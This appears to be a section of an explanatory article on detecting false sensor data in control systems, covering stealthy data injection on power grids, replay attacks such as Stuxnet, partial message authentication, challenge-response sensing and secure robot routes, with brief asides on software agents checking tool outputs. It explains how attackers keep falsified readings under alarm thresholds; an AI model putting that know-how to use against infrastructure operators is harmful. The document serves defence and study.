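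Over the hour, the flow meters recorded enough extra water leaving the tank to lower the level by 0.6 metres, yet the level reading did not change. Comparing hourly totals would reveal the mismatch. But small errors in the flow meters also add up, so the longer the period a check covers, the more accurate the meters have to be.

### Deliberate falsification

Random faults rarely satisfy every rule. If a fault replaced the three pipe readings with random whole numbers from 0 to 9, the branches would add up to the main flow only about 5% of the time. An attacker who knows the rule can always choose false readings that pass.

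An attacker who does not know the rules can replay old readings, which satisfied the rules when the sensors produced them and also contain the sensors' natural jitter. Ahmed and Zhou report that Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, replayed sensor data when it attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment plant and destroyed centrifuges. Attackers can also shape false signals to look like ordinary noise. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *ADC* that attacks designed to follow context rules can succeed against object detectors, though less often in images with many objects.

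In a linear system, the number of meters an attacker needs can be calculated. With *m* meters and *n* state variables, control of any

*m* − *n* + 1

meters is always enough for a hidden error. For the pipe this is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. An attacker who controls only the branch meters, for example, can turn (5, 3, 2) into (5, 4, 1).

A carefully chosen attack on a power grid takes far fewer meters than the formula suggests, because each state variable affects only the meters near it. Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters. An attacker who could choose the meters needed only four to introduce some hidden error, and a program found such an attack in about 110 milliseconds. Giving a specific state variable a specific false value took ten meters in most cases. When the attacker instead had a random 30% of the meters, a hidden attack was possible about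 60% of the time.

The attacker also has to know *H*, which depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Power companies usually keep this information secret, but the researchers point out that commercial maps and satellite photographs reveal part of it. The researchers tested the attacks only in simulation and only with the linear model.

### Measurements that an attacker cannot change

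The same mathematics can be used to work out which meters to protect against these attacks. If the pipe's operator protects the main meter and the first branch meter, an attacker can change only the third reading, and after any change the readings no longer balance. Protecting a single meter is not enough, because the attacker can falsify the other two so that all three still balance.

According to *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, protecting a set of "basic measurements" is both necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Dán and Sandberg explain that this takes *n* meters, chosen so that they alone determine the whole state. The guarantee therefore requires protecting many meters, about 300 in the grid with 300 junctions.

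An operator with less money can still make attacks harder. For each meter, Dán and Sandberg calculate the smallest number of meters an attacker would have to falsify to change that meter's reading unnoticed. One of their methods repeatedly protects the meter that appears in most of these smallest attacks. Protecting the equipment that forwards all of a substation's readings covers several meters at once, so complete protection can take far fewer than *n* devices. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) addresses how to protect only selected state variables at the lowest cost.

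A sensor can protect a reading by attaching an authentication code calculated with a secret key. An attacker who changes the reading without knowing the key cannot produce a matching code. Ahmed and Zhou write that industrial plants rarely use such codes, because their devices have little computing power and often stay in service for 15 to 20 years. In cars, a basic message on the internal network has room for only 64 bits of data, so adding a code may require extra messages.

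In *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jovanov and Pajic (2017) prove that for linear systems, authenticating sensor messages only occasionally is enough to either keep the error in the state estimate bounded or expose the attacker. This holds even if the attacker knows when messages will be authenticated and can falsify all the others, from every sensor. In three case studies on cars, authenticating fewer than 10% of messages kept control performance satisfactory.

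The drifting tank shows why this works. Suppose there is one reading a minute, and every tenth reading is authenticated and correct. If the false readings had drifted 0.09 metres from the truth, the next authenticated reading would cause a jump and set off an alarm. To stay hidden, the attacker has to bring the error back down before that reading. With an allowance of 0.02 metres per reading, the error can grow for five minutes and must then shrink for five, so it never exceeds 0.1 metres.

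A code protects a message only on its way from the sensor. If somebody holds a lighter under a thermometer, the thermometer sends a false temperature with a valid code.

A measurement from an independent source can expose such tampering, but that source may also have weaknesses. Power companies can install phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current and use satellite signals to record the exact time. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) describes them as a powerful defence but costly to deploy widely. Fake satellite signals can also corrupt their timestamps. When a software agent checks a result with a second query through the same faulty tool, as in ToxicBench, the check is even less independent.

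### Sending a signal and checking the echo

Some sensors can test whether a signal is genuine without a second source. An *active sensor*, such as a radar, sends out energy and measures what comes back. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes a method called PyCRA, in which the sensor stops transmitting for a few milliseconds at random moments. The real object cannot reflect a signal that the sensor never sent, so if a signal still arrives, somebody else is sending it.

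An attacker can watch for the pause and switch off too, but no physical device can do so instantly. In one example, the attacker's signal takes 2 milliseconds to fade. The sensor's own signal takes about 15 times as long, which could hide the attacker's. PyCRA therefore predicts how the sensor's own signal should fade and subtracts the prediction from the measurement. A large residual reveals the attack.

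The attacker also has to notice when the sensor starts transmitting again, so PyCRA resumes with a weak signal that is hard to distinguish from noise. An attacker who resumes too early is exposed by transmitting during the pause, but waiting gives the sensor time to collect genuine readings. The attacker's delay grows with the square of the reduction in signal strength, so cutting the strength to a third makes the delay nine times as long.

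Repeating the test makes it harder to stay hidden. If an attacker has a chance *α* of resuming too early at each pause, the probability of detecting the attack within *K* pauses is at least

1 − (1 − *α*)^*K*.

With a 1% chance at each pause, this is about 63% after 100 pauses.

Shoukry and colleagues built the method into a magnetic sensor of the kind that anti-lock brakes rely on to measure how fast a wheel turns. In a simulation of a car braking on ice, an attacker made one sensor report too low a speed, and the car skidded off the road.

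PyCRA does not work for passive sensors such as thermometers, because they send out no signal to interrupt. It also assumes that the attacker cannot reach the sensor's hardware or software and that the measured object is genuine. A cardboard car reflects the sensor's real laser pulses, so its echo would stop and start with the pulses.

Software agents can probe a tool similarly, as SilentGuard did by swapping a filter's value. The test exposes a tool that ignores the filter, but not one that responds to every change and still returns wrong data.

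### Limiting the damage

If engineers can't rule out undetected errors, they can calculate how large those errors can become and leave a safety margin. For example, if a tank's level reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres without triggering an alarm, the controller can stop the pump 0.1 metres short of the usual cutoff level.

Whether there is such a limit depends on what happens to an error over time. Suppose an attacker can add 0.02 units of error at each step without an alarm, while a share *s* of the existing error disappears by itself. The error stops growing when these two amounts are equal:

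largest error = 0.02 / *s*.

If 10% of the error disappears at each step, the error never exceeds 0.2. If none disappears, as in the drifting tank, the error can grow without limit. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) shows more generally that if a system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves, an attacker who keeps the residual within its normal limits can push the system only into a bounded set of states.

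In this example, halving the amount an attacker can add also halves the largest error. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) therefore advises designers to choose the smallest possible threshold. Normal noise limits how small the threshold can be, and even a sensible threshold causes some false alarms.

Those false alarms can hide an attack. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) calculates limits on the errors that attackers can cause while triggering alarms exactly as often as normal noise does. But *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) points out that an absolute limit is impossible against such attackers. If operators expect alarms on 1% of readings, an attacker can falsify that 1% by any amount. The paper therefore calculates a limit that holds only with a certain probability.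 An absolute limit requires a system that responds to every alarm, or at least discards the reading that caused it.

Urbina and colleagues compare checks by how much damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm. They assume the attacker knows the check and always evades it, so every check would have a detection rate of zero. They also found that false commands to pumps and valves are harder to hide than false sensor readings, presumably because working sensors still measure the commands' effects.

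These calculations require an accurate model and an error that can be small or large, such as an error in a water level. A payment goes either to the right account or to a wrong one, so the agent's operator can limit only the action itself, for example by setting a maximum payment.

### Choosing plans that would expose a falsehood

An agent can also choose actions that would soon make a false picture contradict its observations. *Secure Trajectory Planning Against Undetectable Spoofing Attacks* (Liu, Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2019) applies this idea to a robot with a satellite receiver and a radio sensor that measures the robot's distance from a base station. An attacker can fake the satellite position and change the robot's steering commands, but cannot change the measured distance.

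Suppose the robot is meant to stand still one metre from the base station. The attacker can drive it in a half circle around the station while the satellite receiver keeps showing the original position. The distance remains one metre throughout, so both sensors give the expected readings.

On some routes, this is impossible. If the plan has the robot accelerate as hard as it can directly towards or away from the base station, an attacker needs the robot's full power to match the expected distances and has none left to push it sideways, so any deviation changes the measured distance. The researchers prove that a route is secure exactly when the robot always accelerates in this way and never passes through the station itself.

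A secure route can take longer than the fastest one. In the researchers' example, the secure route takes 3.84 units of time and allows no hidden deviation, while the fastest route takes 1.5 and allows a hidden deviation of up to 8.49 units of distance. The numbers for the fastest route are inconsistent with the example's stated acceleration limit, under which an attacker could cause a deviation of at most 2.25 units of distance in 1.5 units of time. The proof that secure routes allow no hidden deviation does not depend on the example.

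The method also restricts where the robot can go. A robot that starts by moving directly towards or away from the station can securely reach only points on the same line and on the same side of the station. If the robot has only a satellite receiver, no route is secure, because the attacker can always fake the position the robot expects. The proof also assumes noiseless sensors, and with real sensors an attacker could hide small deviations in the noise.
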